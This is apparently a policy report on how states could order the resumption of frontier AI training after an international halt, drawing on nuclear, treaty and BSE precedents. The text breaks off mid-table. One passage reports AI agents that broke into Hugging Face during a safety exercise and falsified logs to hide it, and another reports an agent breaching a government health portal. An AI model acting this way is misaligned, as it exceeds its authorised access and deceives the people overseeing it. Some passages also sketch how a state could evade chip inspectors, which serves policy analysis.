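# How to decide the order in which states resume frontier AI training after an international halt

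## What it means to order a resumption, and what existing proposals say

A frontier AI training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its day. Thousands of specialised chips process text and other data for weeks or months, while a program adjusts a very large set of numbers in the model until it performs well. Engineers measure a run's size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Models trained with more FLOP have generally been more capable. Frontier runs also need so many expensive chips that outsiders might be able to notice them.

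Here, a halt is an international agreement under which states stop AI training above a set size, the cap. No such agreement exists, but if one did, states would eventually want to train above the cap again. They could raise it for everyone on the same day or for some states before others, in which case someone would have to decide who goes first. A state's resumption is its return, with the agreement's permission, to training above the original cap. The order is the sequence in which states resume, and a state's place is its position in that sequence. The order might depend on how easily other states can check what a country's chips are doing, its safety record, how capable its models are, its population, a lottery, or a rotation that the states negotiate.

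No published proposal appears to specify the order in which states would resume training. The relevant evidence comes from draft AI agreements and from other fields in which states took turns or resumed a halted activity at different times. Most claims about how such an order would work are therefore inferences, and are less certain than claims about what a given treaty provides.

### A halt on paper

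In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describe how a halt could work and provide a full example text. In their draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that prevents anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until people know how to build it safely. They say this may take decades and concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

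The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers need approval from the coalition's authorities for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which the authorities then monitor. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, and people could keep using existing AI. The cap is deliberately low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. Two models near the frontier in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, would both have exceeded it.

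An H100, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit of comparison, performs very roughly 10^15 useful operations per second in training. The draft bars anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. Ten thousand would pass 10^24 in a little over a day. A state with a large data centre could therefore exceed the cap almost as soon as it resumed training, with or without permission, which is why the draft relies on inspectors and mandatory reporting of chips.

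A fixed cap on training computation also permits more capable models over time, because algorithms and data improve. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP will be more capable on the day a halt begins than one trained with the same amount now, and more capable still on the day the halt ends. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research on AI algorithms to slow this change, and they would let the parties adjust the thresholds later.

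### Lifting it for everyone, or state by state

The terms used here for the end of a halt come from *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). A relaxation condition raises the cap once it is met, and a termination condition ends the agreement for good. Finke starts from the cap in the MIRI draft and expects a series of gradual increases, with the same increase for every party.

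If all states resume training at the same time, they only have to decide whether the world is ready. If they resume in order, they also have to decide who waits. Suppose state A may train from January and state B from July. For six months, B has to trust that A is staying within the limits of its permission. B also shares the risk from A's training run, since a system that escaped human control would not be confined to A's territory. And B falls behind, because A has a six-month head start, meaning the time a state can train before a given rival may do so.

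Scher and colleagues' argument for a worldwide halt also raises a problem for staggered resumption. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused without enforcement elsewhere, the pause would hold until the next closest actor caught up, probably in a couple of years. Under a staggered resumption, every waiting state would be agreeing to the same position as a state that paused alone.

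The best reason to have an order is probably caution. If one state trains under close watch, the others learn something before they start, and they can still stop if it goes badly. Another reason is that states will not all be ready on the same day. Finke suggests that a relaxation condition might require every signatory to submit a report on its plans for advanced AI. The Paris Agreement on climate change has a comparable duty, but only 57 of 194 parties had submitted the national plans due in February 2025 by that September. If a halt ended only when the last report came in, every state would have to wait for the slowest signatory. Letting each state resume once its own report was in would create an unplanned order.

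The MIRI draft's conditions for lifting restrictions differ widely in how well they could distinguish one state from another. One of the three that Finke quotes is an "established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods", meaning that experts agree there are working methods for making a superintelligence do what people intend. Once such methods are publicly known, they give no reason to let one state train before another, although states might still differ in how well they apply them.

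An inspector could, however, check the draft's condition of strong controls on misuse and proliferation country by country, since one country may guard its models well while its neighbour does not. The condition could therefore serve as a gate, a minimum standard a state must meet before it can take up a place in the order. This use is an inference, since Scher and colleagues propose the con­dition for lifting restrictions, not for deciding whether a single state may resume.

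The remaining condition that Finke quotes is the creation of a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution. Finke assumes that everyone outside the project would stay under the original cap. This is the closest either work comes to an order, with a joint project resuming first and no date set for any state to follow. Finke warns that the project would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation and, if it succeeded, could become powerful compared with any single signatory. Finke adds that a state whose participation was required to end the halt would have considerable influence over keeping it in force. The same would hold in a queue of states, where state A could hold back state B by not finishing a step that must come before B resumes.

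### How earlier treaties end

Finke looked for precedents in eight agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, counting the ozone convention and its protocol as one. None specifies criteria that would void the treaty entirely once met. They mostly regulate withdrawal by a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its aim.

| Agreement | Duration | What became of it |
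|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | About 14 years, then open to termination on two years' notice | Japan gave notice |
| Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968) | 25 years at first | North Korea withdrew in 2003; many parties do not recognise the withdrawal |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | No party has withdrawn |
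| Vienna Convention (1985) and Montreal Protocol (1987) on the ozone layer | No end date; a party may withdraw after four years | No party has withdrawn |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (1991) | 15 years, with five-year extensions | The Soviet Union collapsed during the term; the later New START has expired |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | No end date; a party may withdraw after three years | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |
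| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | No party has withdrawn |

The Washington treaty comes closest to an exception, since one party's notice ended it for all of them. But the trigger was a government's wish to be free of the limits, and the treaty had no test of whether the naval race was over. The survey is mainly a warning for an order of resumption, because the treaties cover unilateral withdrawal at length, often by a state citing "extraordinary events". They contain little on how the parties might release one another from a limit, which an order would have to do. Eight treaties are a small sample, and Finke chose them for their likeness to an AI agreement, so precedents may well exist in other fields.

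The mechanism for weakening or ending an AI agreement has, in Finke's words, "received little attention", because the first proposals dealt with the restrictions themselves. Some people see the lack of consensus on this mechanism as a barrier to reaching an agreement. Finke recommends settling this later, during a five-year halt in which a new organisation would work out conditions for relaxing the restrictions. These conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the halt by two years or end it.

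Finke's proposal is modeled on the Vienna Convention, whose parties committed to research on the ozone layer and left binding limits to a later protocol. Unlike the convention, the proposal would put the limits in force from the start and defer only the conditions for lifting them.

States could postpone deciding the order in the same way. They would then sign without knowing their places, which might make signing easier because no state would yet have been given a late one. But in the fifth year, a state that expected a late place could refuse to agree to the conditions and hope for termination, which would free all states at once.

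### Party, allowance and gap

Before the parties can rank states by any criterion, they have to settle what counts as one state, how much training each place in the order permits, and how much time separates the places. No text settles these points for AI, but the MIRI draft's thresholds and Finke's assumptions provide some basis for reasoning about them.

The number of parties strongly affects how long the last one waits. Finke assumes that the members of NATO and China sign, which makes 33 states. If each has its own place in the order and the places are six months apart, the last state waits 16 years. Twenty-three of NATO's 32 members also belong to the European Union, so treating the EU as one party reduces the number of places to 11 and the last wait to five years. A developer can easily move its work from one EU country to another, so placing France ahead of Germany would mean little.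 There is also precedent for grouping states, since the Washington treaty named the British Empire as a single party. However, the EU members would have to divide one permission among themselves, where they might have had 23.

Taiwan is harder to place because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and Beijing claims it as part of China. Beijing would be very unlikely to accept a separate place for Taiwan, Taipei would be just as unlikely to accept one shared with China, and leaving Taiwan out would give it little reason to cooperate. The World Trade Organization got around a similar problem by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory", and a halt agreement could likewise list territories that hold chips without ruling on who is sovereign over them. It is doubtful that Beijing would accept this for a technology with military uses. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling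 for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the two presidents' meeting in November, Xi raised Taiwan and AI safety in the same conversation.

Many other states have no large cluster of chips. A place in the order is worth nothing to them unless they can build a data centre in time, rent one abroad, or trade the place away. Renting makes it unclear whose permission applies when a company from one country trains on chips in another. The same problem already arises in export policy. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese firms can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A halt would also need a rule that covers chips rented abroad. The simplest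 would require both the state where the chips are located and the state where the developer is based to have reached their places in the order. Otherwise the first state to resume could sell its early place to developers from every country still waiting.

The allowance is the amount of training a state may do when its turn comes. The parties could remove the cap for that state, raise the limit on each run, say to 10^25 FLOP, or set a total for all its runs together. Ten thousand H100s complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 12 days, so a state with that limit per run and a six-month lead could do about 15 of them in succession. A total of 10^25 FLOP would permit only one such run, or ten at a tenth of the size. If the fear is that a single very large run produces something uncontrollable, the limit per run matters most. A rival worried about losing its market or its military position will also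 care about the total. An agreement could set both, and it could keep every permitted run under the kind of approval and monitoring that the MIRI draft already requires between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

Finke's idea of gradual increases suggests a further variant, in which all states take a turn at 10^25 FLOP before any of them moves on to 10^26. No state would then be permitted runs more than ten times the size of another's. With 11 parties and six-month gaps, however, the last party would wait five years to begin the first round. Rounds therefore only make sense with few parties, or with tiers, which are groups of states that resume on the same date. With four tiers at six-month intervals, the last group would start after 18 months. Because algorithms improve in the meantime, a late state would get a more capable model from the same allowance than an early one did. This makes waiting less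 of a disadvantage, but it also means that the last runs in a round could be the most dangerous.

The gap is the time between one place in the order and the next. If it is meant as a precaution, it has to be long enough to train, test and inspect a model, so that the other states can learn from the previous run. The next place could open on a fixed date or only once inspectors have cleared the previous run. A fixed date lets waiting states plan, but it arrives even if the previous run went badly. Requiring clearance is safer, but the state in front or a biased inspector could use it to delay the others. A reasonable compromise would be a minimum period plus clearance, with a deadline for the inspectors' verdict.

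Two figures from Finke, collected for a different purpose, are relevant to how long a gap can be. The fastest completed build of a frontier data centre took about four months, and the fastest planned build at gigawatt scale is expected to take 12 months. A state that is not allowed to build before its turn must wait for the gap plus the construction time. If it is allowed to build while it waits, it will have an idle or half-used data centre that it could use to break the cap within days.

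The other figure is the notice period for withdrawal. Finke recommends letting a state withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, but only because some capable states might stay outside the agreement. A state four years from its turn to resume could then be training in four months if it found a plausible pretext. States at the back of the queue therefore need more of some other reason to stay as the queue gets longer.

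### The position at the end of November 2026

Individual companies paused some of their own training during 2026, but no states have agreed to a halt, though the United States and China are talking about AI. China's commerce ministry said that the two countries held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and the White House said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The agreement also included a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

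It is unclear whether the November session took place as a separate meeting. Before the presidents met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He said in a speech that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. When the presidents met on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua, whose account mentions no limit on training and no separate session of the dialogue.

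The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", but he gave no details of their content, timetable or method, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent described one concrete result, an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that this understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

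This is far from a cap, and further still from an agreed order for lifting one. An exchange on testing methods could eventually help states judge one another's safety, and an incident channel could carry a warning if a training run went wrong. But in the same interview, The Straits Times reports, Bessent also said that American laboratories must keep their technological lead, and according to VOA, Trump has said he opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their halt would give up the American lead. A government that rejects a halt for that reason will not readily accept a place in the resumption order that gives up the same lead, and China has no more reason to accept an order that restores it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, with their disputes over AI chips and export controls still open,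 according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

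## Ordering by readiness for verification

Under this rule, a state resumes once other states can check its training. This addresses the fear of cheating, since states still waiting can check for themselves that a state that has resumed is staying within its allowance. The rule also gives states some control over their place in the order, because a government that wants to resume sooner can open its data centres to inspection sooner.

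Verification does much less to prevent accidents. Inspectors who monitored every step of state A's training run would know that it stayed within, say, 10^25 FLOP, but they would not know whether the resulting model was safe.

### Tests from the MIRI draft

Others can measure compliance with several of the duties in the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues wrote these duties to police a halt, so using them as tests for resumption is this report's inference, as are the specific tests in the middle column.

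| Duty in the draft | Possible test before a state resumes | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| Declare all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days, with the location, type and number of chips | Inspectors' own counts match the register at sites they pick at random | Yes for large clusters, doubtful below about 100 chips |
| Update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips | Four updates in a row contain no unexplained gaps | Yes |
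| Accept continuous checks at declared sites | Inspectors can measure how much computation a run has used | Probably, with people on site |
| Open a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect it | The state has admitted inspectors on time in unannounced trials | Yes, if the government consents |

A state that declared its chips on the last permitted day and then filed four clean updates would pass the register test about 16 months after the halt began. To close some loopholes, the draft keeps broken chips on the register until inspectors have watched their destruction, and it bars owners from rotating small stocks between sites to avoid monitoring.

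A state can meet all its duties under the halt and still not be ready to resume. During the halt, inspectors only have to establish that nobody is doing a large training run. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Inspectors can therefore insist on slow cables, which leave a data centre able to serve users but not to train. When a state resumes training, it needs the fast cables back, and the inspectors lose their simplest check.

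They then have to follow the run itself. The draft has a procedure for this, but only for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Before the run starts, the developer hands over its training code, its data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors check the methods against an approved list, and the coalition's technical body can demand copies of the model during training or order a pause. The technical body may also rerun declared work to check the declaration. The procedure doesn't depend on the upper limit, so the parties could probably extend it to larger runs. A state would show its readiness by first completing the whole procedure with a smaller run.

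### What inspectors can check today

How easily inspectors can find chips depends mostly on the size of the cluster. Scher and colleagues consider data centres with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Large sites have substations and give off heat that satellites can detect. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so a cluster of 100 uses no more electricity than 100 average American homes. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records, informants and surveillance of the black market to find clusters of that size.

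Under the draft's timetable, authorities would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Registering the smallest would take two years. A state could therefore file a complete register on day 120, and other states might need another 20 months to become confident that it was complete.

The parties could decide that the smallest clusters matter little for resumption, since 100 H100s need almost four months to reach even 10^24 FLOP. But tolerating them would become riskier over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If their proposed restrictions on research failed to slow this, about 11 chips could do after two years what 100 can do now. States late in the order would then face a stricter test than early ones did.

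Remote monitoring would make all of this less intrusive, but it is not ready. According to Scher and colleagues, current technology probably has security flaws that would let chip owners bypass it. They adopt a 2024 estimate that chip-based controls able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and they know of no significant progress since. Retrofitting existing chips might take another year or two. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues are more optimistic about controlling computation in general, but they too single out hardware modifications as not yet ready.

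*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a more modest method, in which an auditor sends short calculations to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work, which should make the method more acceptable to companies. But it can only test chips the auditor already knows about.

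For now, verification requires inspectors on site. If they still cannot tell what the chips are doing, the draft requires the owner to switch the chips off. Ordering states by readiness today would therefore largely mean ordering them by their willingness to admit foreign inspectors. Military and intelligence sites are the hardest case, and the draft allows less physical access there. The parties could handle this by letting a state use its allowance only at sites with full access and keeping its other chips under the rules of the halt.

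Inspectors may also have to check how a state uses its new models. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a model than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. In August 2025 they did not think existing models were obviously capable enough for such use to matter much. A model trained after the halt would be more capable, so that judgement may not apply to it.

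### The nuclear precedent

Since 1999, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has sorted states by something like readiness. Its inspectors check that governments do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. For some states, the agency goes further and finds that all nuclear material in the country has remained in peaceful use, which it calls the broader conclusion.

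To be eligible, a state needs both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. According to the IAEA, 182 states had the agreement in 2024, and 137 of those also had the protocol. The protocol requires a state to declare all aspects of its nuclear fuel cycle and give inspectors wider access, according to a document published by Iran Watch. Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, says it grew out of the discovery of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme after the first Gulf War.

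The agency's secretariat then looks for signs that the state has diverted declared material, misused declared facilities or hidden material and activities, as Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) explains. It compares the state's reports with inspection results and other analysis. If it finds none, it draws the broader conclusion, and it repeats the evaluation every year. For most other states with a protocol, it vouches only for the material they have declared.

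A state that receives the conclusion moves to "integrated safeguards", which an IAEA report defines as the "optimum combination" of the measures available under both agreements. Inspectors plan the old and new checks together instead of adding one set to the other, so they can focus on where checks are still useful. The conclusion allowed the agency to move to integrated safeguards in the United Arab Emirates, according to Gulf News' *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*.

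The IAEA first drew the conclusion in its statement for 1999, according to its *Excerpts from Introductory Statement to Board of Governors*. Only eight states had a protocol in force at about that time, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group: Australia, the Holy See, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, Monaco, New Zealand and Uzbekistan. The first states to qualify must have been among them. Australia was the first to sign, in September 1997, according to the IAEA's *First Accession to Additional Safeguards Protocol* (1997), and its protocol took effect that December, according to the Acronym Institute. The first states to qualify had therefore been under the protocol for about two years at most.

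Japan took longer. It has received the conclusion every year since 2004, according to a statement by the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna (2026), so it waited at least four years after its protocol came into force. Japan has a large nuclear industry, including a reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, while the Holy See has none. The Emirates first obtained the conclusion for 2022, and Morocco for 2024, a quarter of a century after the first states.

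The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) gives the latest count, for 2025, as 75 states, with another 63 still under evaluation. The count was 72 at the end of 2020, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*. If it kept rising by three every five years, the agency would need about a century to get through those 63 states.

The order of these states depended on when they accepted the protocol and how long the secretariat took to evaluate them, and nobody ranked them. This is encouraging for AI because it shows that an international body can decide such cases one at a time without negotiating a list. But these states had little reason to fight over their positions, since Morocco, for example, lost nothing when Japan qualified 20 years earlier. A state waiting to resume AI training could lose a market or a military advantage.

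Governments have tied the broader conclusion to a larger reward at least once. UN Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, asked the IAEA to report as soon as the agency had reached the broader conclusion for Iran. The request appears under the heading "Terminations" in the text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). Iran began applying the Additional Protocol provisionally in January 2016 and stopped in February 2021, after the United States had left the deal. The agency has since lost track of highly enriched uranium that Iran had declared. A state will probably submit to intrusive checks only as long as it believes the promised permission will follow.

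An AI inspectorate's workload would also differ from the IAEA's. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Scher and colleagues put the number of declared nuclear facilities at over 700, which suggests about four visits per facility each year. An AI inspectorate would have fewer large sites to watch, but it would have to monitor them continuously because a data centre can exceed the original cap in a day.

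### Large stocks, rival inspectors and hidden sites

States with many chips will object that the rule punishes them for their size. A country with one data centre could pass within months, while the United States and China were still looking for small clusters in universities and start-ups. The delay might be shorter than their stocks suggest, since most chips are in relatively few facilities and those are the easiest to find. The two countries could also start early by testing verification methods on each other before the full agreement takes effect, as Scher and colleagues propose.

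The test should limit the absolute number of chips a state has missing, rather than the percentage. If every state had to account for 99 percent of its chips, a state with 10,000 H100s could have 100 missing, and these would need almost four months to reach 10^24 FLOP. A state with a million could have 10,000 missing, which could get there in little more than a day. Limiting the absolute number would make large states wait somewhat longer, which is justified because other states have more to fear from them.

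China could object even to that. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into the country. Official sales records would not show where these chips are, so an honest Chinese government might struggle to prove that its register was complete. Paying owners to hand over undeclared chips, which the draft suggests, would help more than threatening them.

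A more serious problem is that inspectors from a rival state can cause delay. Under the draft, a run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side may refuse or demand changes. While both countries are waiting, each has some reason to be fair, because the other can retaliate. But if the United States passed first, its inspectors could lengthen their country's head start by finding fault with China's data centres. Smaller states could not retaliate against unfair inspections.

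Certifying the United States and China on the same day would preserve the threat of retaliation until both had passed. For all other states, inspectors should have to reach a verdict by a deadline and give reasons tied to a published test. The IAEA is a better model for this than the MIRI draft because its secretariat, rather than a rival government, draws the broader conclusion. The state next in line should not certify readiness for AI training, but who should is a separate question.

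The draft also has a weakness in the opposite direction. Challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, require consensus in the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, so the promise of access within 24 hours means little for the two most important states unless they give up this veto. Before a state takes up its place, the parties could require it to consent in advance to a certain number of inspections, perhaps the 20 per year that the draft sets as a maximum.

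Even then, a state could pass verification at every declared site and train somewhere else. To complete a secret run of 10^25 FLOP during a six-month gap, it would need about 640 H100s, which would cost around $20 million at 2025 prices and draw less than half a megawatt. Scher and colleagues are unsure that anyone would find a site in this size range.

Nuclear experts reply that inspectors must look for what a state has not declared, which is why the IAEA requires the Additional Protocol. For chips, this means tracing sales, examining sites with unusual power use, interviewing technicians and protecting whistleblowers. These methods can make a large secret project very risky for a state, but they cannot rule out a small one. Inspectors should therefore report the largest cluster they could have missed, instead of certifying that there is none. If that is 1,000 H100s, a cheating state could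 use about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for training in six months, and the other states could decide whether to accept that risk.

### A pass mark or a score

The parties could either set a pass mark for these tests and let each state resume once it passes, or score every state and let the highest-scoring state resume first.

If states are ranked by a readiness score, their order may depend on arbitrary weights. Suppose state A gets 90 points for accounting for its chips and 60 for access, while state B gets 70 and 85. With equal weights, B leads by 77.5 to 75. If accounting counts for 60 percent, A leads by 78 to 76. Neither weighting is obviously wrong, and each government would defend the one that put it first. A score would also rank some state first even if none was ready, and every state would benefit if its rivals scored low.

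With a pass mark, one state's success does not push another back, so states can share methods and even help each other qualify. Belfield proposes a pass mark for chips. An international agency would certify states' rules for frontier AI, and only states with certified rules could import the most advanced chips. A pass mark also seems the better choice for resumption. States would have to meet it before they resumed training, and other criteria could supplement it.

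They would probably have to, because a pass mark may not produce much of an order. If the halt lasted five years, as Finke suggests, most cooperative states would have time to pass before it ended, and they would all be eligible on the same day. The pass mark would hold back states that joined late or resisted inspection, but it would not determine which of the others should go first.

A pass mark can also leave states waiting indefinitely, as with the 63 states under evaluation at the IAEA. A state can also miss it through no fault of its own. For 2025, the IAEA again could not conclude that all nuclear material in Ukraine remained in peaceful activities, because conditions outside Ukraine's control prevented the agency from verifying some declared material. A state that fails should at least learn what is missing and when it can try again.

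Finally, the parties have to choose a level that present technology can support. If they required monitoring built into the chips, no state could resume until that monitoring had been developed, which might take two to five years. With inspectors instead, a cooperative state could pass after about 16 months if the other parties tolerated some uncertainty about clusters below 100 chips; otherwise, it would need at least two years.

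## Ordering by safety record

Under this rule, the states with the best safety records would resume training first. Inspectors can establish that a state stays within its allowance, but they can't establish that its developers will avoid an accident, and the state's past conduct is better evidence of that. A government that wanted an early place would have to make its companies more careful.

A state's safety record could consist of the incidents its developers have caused, the quality of its regulation, or its compliance during the halt. A state can rank differently on each of these. A country with strict laws may have a reckless company, and a country with no frontier developer will have no incidents.

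### What data exists

The public learns about AI incidents mostly from the companies themselves and from journalists. VOA describes two incidents from 2026. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents (AI systems that act on their own) built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

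Governments have not agreed on what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the planned channel between Washington and Beijing might cover any agent that gains unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would probably meet Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's, so the choice of threshold alone could change a country's incident count.

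There are many texts on AI regulation but no agreed way to grade them. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 lists the risks of models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, and it recommends that developers validate safety during training. But the framework is only guidance, as the analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. China's binding rules let regulators inspect training data and algorithms, but they apply to companies that offer an AI service to the public, so they might not cover a model that a laboratory uses only internally. In the United States, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside laboratories during training, but current regulation does not require this. A grader who gave points for binding inspection of training data would credit China, but one who gave points only for an independent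 evaluator's legal right to follow a training run would credit neither country.

Data on compliance does not exist yet because there has been no halt. During a halt, inspectors would record late declarations, refused visits and unapproved runs in the same way for every party, so this would be the easiest of the three kinds of record to compare. However, it would mainly show whether a government keeps its promises, which a government can do even if its laboratories are careless. Much of the same conduct would also count towards readiness for verification, so the parties would have to avoid counting it twice.

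### How countries earn a BSE status

The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) has long classified countries by something like a safety record for bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease. Cattle usually catch the classical form from feed containing the remains of infected ruminants. People can probably catch a related disease from contaminated beef, so importers want to know how likely a country's cattle are to carry BSE.

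WOAH's *Terrestrial Animal Health Code* sorts countries into three risk categories for mad cow disease. To be classed as negligible risk, a country must show that for at least eight years it has kept ruminant protein out of cattle feed, tested cattle with suspicious symptoms and destroyed any infected animals. It must also have had no home-grown cases in that time, or have kept the risk of further spread under control. A country that meets all the conditions, but has met some of them for less than eight years, is classed as controlled risk. Any other country is classed as undetermined risk.

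A government applies for BSE risk status by filling in a questionnaire, according to WOAH's *Bovine spongiform encephalopathy*. A group of BSE experts makes a recommendation, WOAH's Scientific Commission assesses the application, and the delegates of all members adopt the list each May. Countries must reconfirm their status every year, and the Commission can suspend it in between. The May 2026 list has 53 members with negligible risk and four with controlled risk, while China and the United Kingdom have negligible-risk status for named zones. Like the pass mark for verification, the system sorts countries into large groups but does not rank them individually.

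The eight years have a biological basis. BSE takes from two to more than ten years to produce symptoms, so a shorter period without cases would prove little. AI has no known incubation period, and a fault might appear during training or only after months of use.

The scheme has also taken into account how hard a country looks for the disease. Under older rules in the OIE's *Terrestrial Animal Health Code*, a country with over a million adult cattle and a controlled risk had to collect 300,000 surveillance points within seven years. A sample from a cow aged four to seven with symptoms of BSE earned 750 points, and one from a healthy cow of the same age at slaughter earned 0.2, so 400 sick cows earned as many points as 1.5 million healthy ones. A country could not qualify without testing, but testing still depended on farmers to hand over sick animals.

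WOAH depends on governments in the same way. According to its *Recognition of the Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy Risk Status of Members* (2026), a draft of this year's resolution, the information WOAH publishes comes from members' own declarations, and WOAH takes no responsibility for a status based on inaccurate or late reports. Members must notify WOAH immediately if BSE occurs.

### Canada's case in 2003

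On 20 May 2003, Canada announced that one cow in Alberta had tested positive for BSE (mad cow disease). More than 40 countries closed their borders to Canadian cattle and beef, according to Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada's *Evaluation of AAFC's Program Response to the BSE Crisis* (2011). Canada had been exporting 20,000 live cattle a week, and this trade stopped. Beef exports, worth about C$4.1 billion in 2002, fell to almost zero that summer, according to Poulin and Boame's *Mad cow disease and beef trade*. The United States readmitted some cuts of beef within four months but kept out live cattle for two years. The Canadian government budgeted C$2.1 billion for relief and restructuring.

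That September, Alberta's premier, Ralph Klein, said that any self-respecting rancher would have "shot, shovelled and shut up", according to The Western Producer's *Klein's BSE comment questioned* (2003). Klein later explained that he was repeating frustrations he had heard in rural areas, not advising anyone to break the law. But the remark described the incentive correctly, because the farmer set off a national crisis by sending the cow to slaughter and would have lost only that animal if he had buried it.

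Nobody knows how many farmers followed this logic. A year later, Alberta's auditor general warned that the province might miss its testing requirements because farmers received no payment for submitting older animals. The province began paying C$150 per sample, according to The Western Producer's *Alta. dangles $150 carrot to encourage BSE testing* (2004). Cost and inconvenience may therefore have deterred farmers as much as fear of a positive result did.

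Further reports did Canada more harm. The United States planned to readmit young live cattle in March 2005, but Canada confirmed two more cases that January. Although no material from either animal had entered food or feed, a federal judge in Montana blocked the reopening and the Senate voted 52 to 46 to keep the border closed. LeRoy, Weerahewa and Anderson (2005), in *Disruption in the Supply Chain for Beef and Pork*, add that some American groups had long opposed Canadian imports and the first case gave them the means to keep the border closed. While it stayed closed, American ranchers received some of the highest prices in recent history. Rivals of a state with a reported AI incident would have a similar interest in exaggerating it.

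Importing governments, not the OIE, closed the borders, but they used OIE criteria, which Canada had itself applied to other countries. Canada's official status was also slow to recover. The OIE's Scientific Commission did not recommend moving Canada from controlled to negligible risk until March 2021, almost 18 years after the cow in Alberta (Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada, *Canada's application for negligible risk status for BSE passes an important milestone*, 2021).

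WOAH has since changed its rules so that a new case is much less damaging. Its members adopted the change in May 2023, and it took full effect after a one-year transition.

| Type of case | Effect on negligible status under the older rules | Effect under the current rules |
|---|---|---|
| Imported animal | None if the country destroys it | None if the country destroys it |
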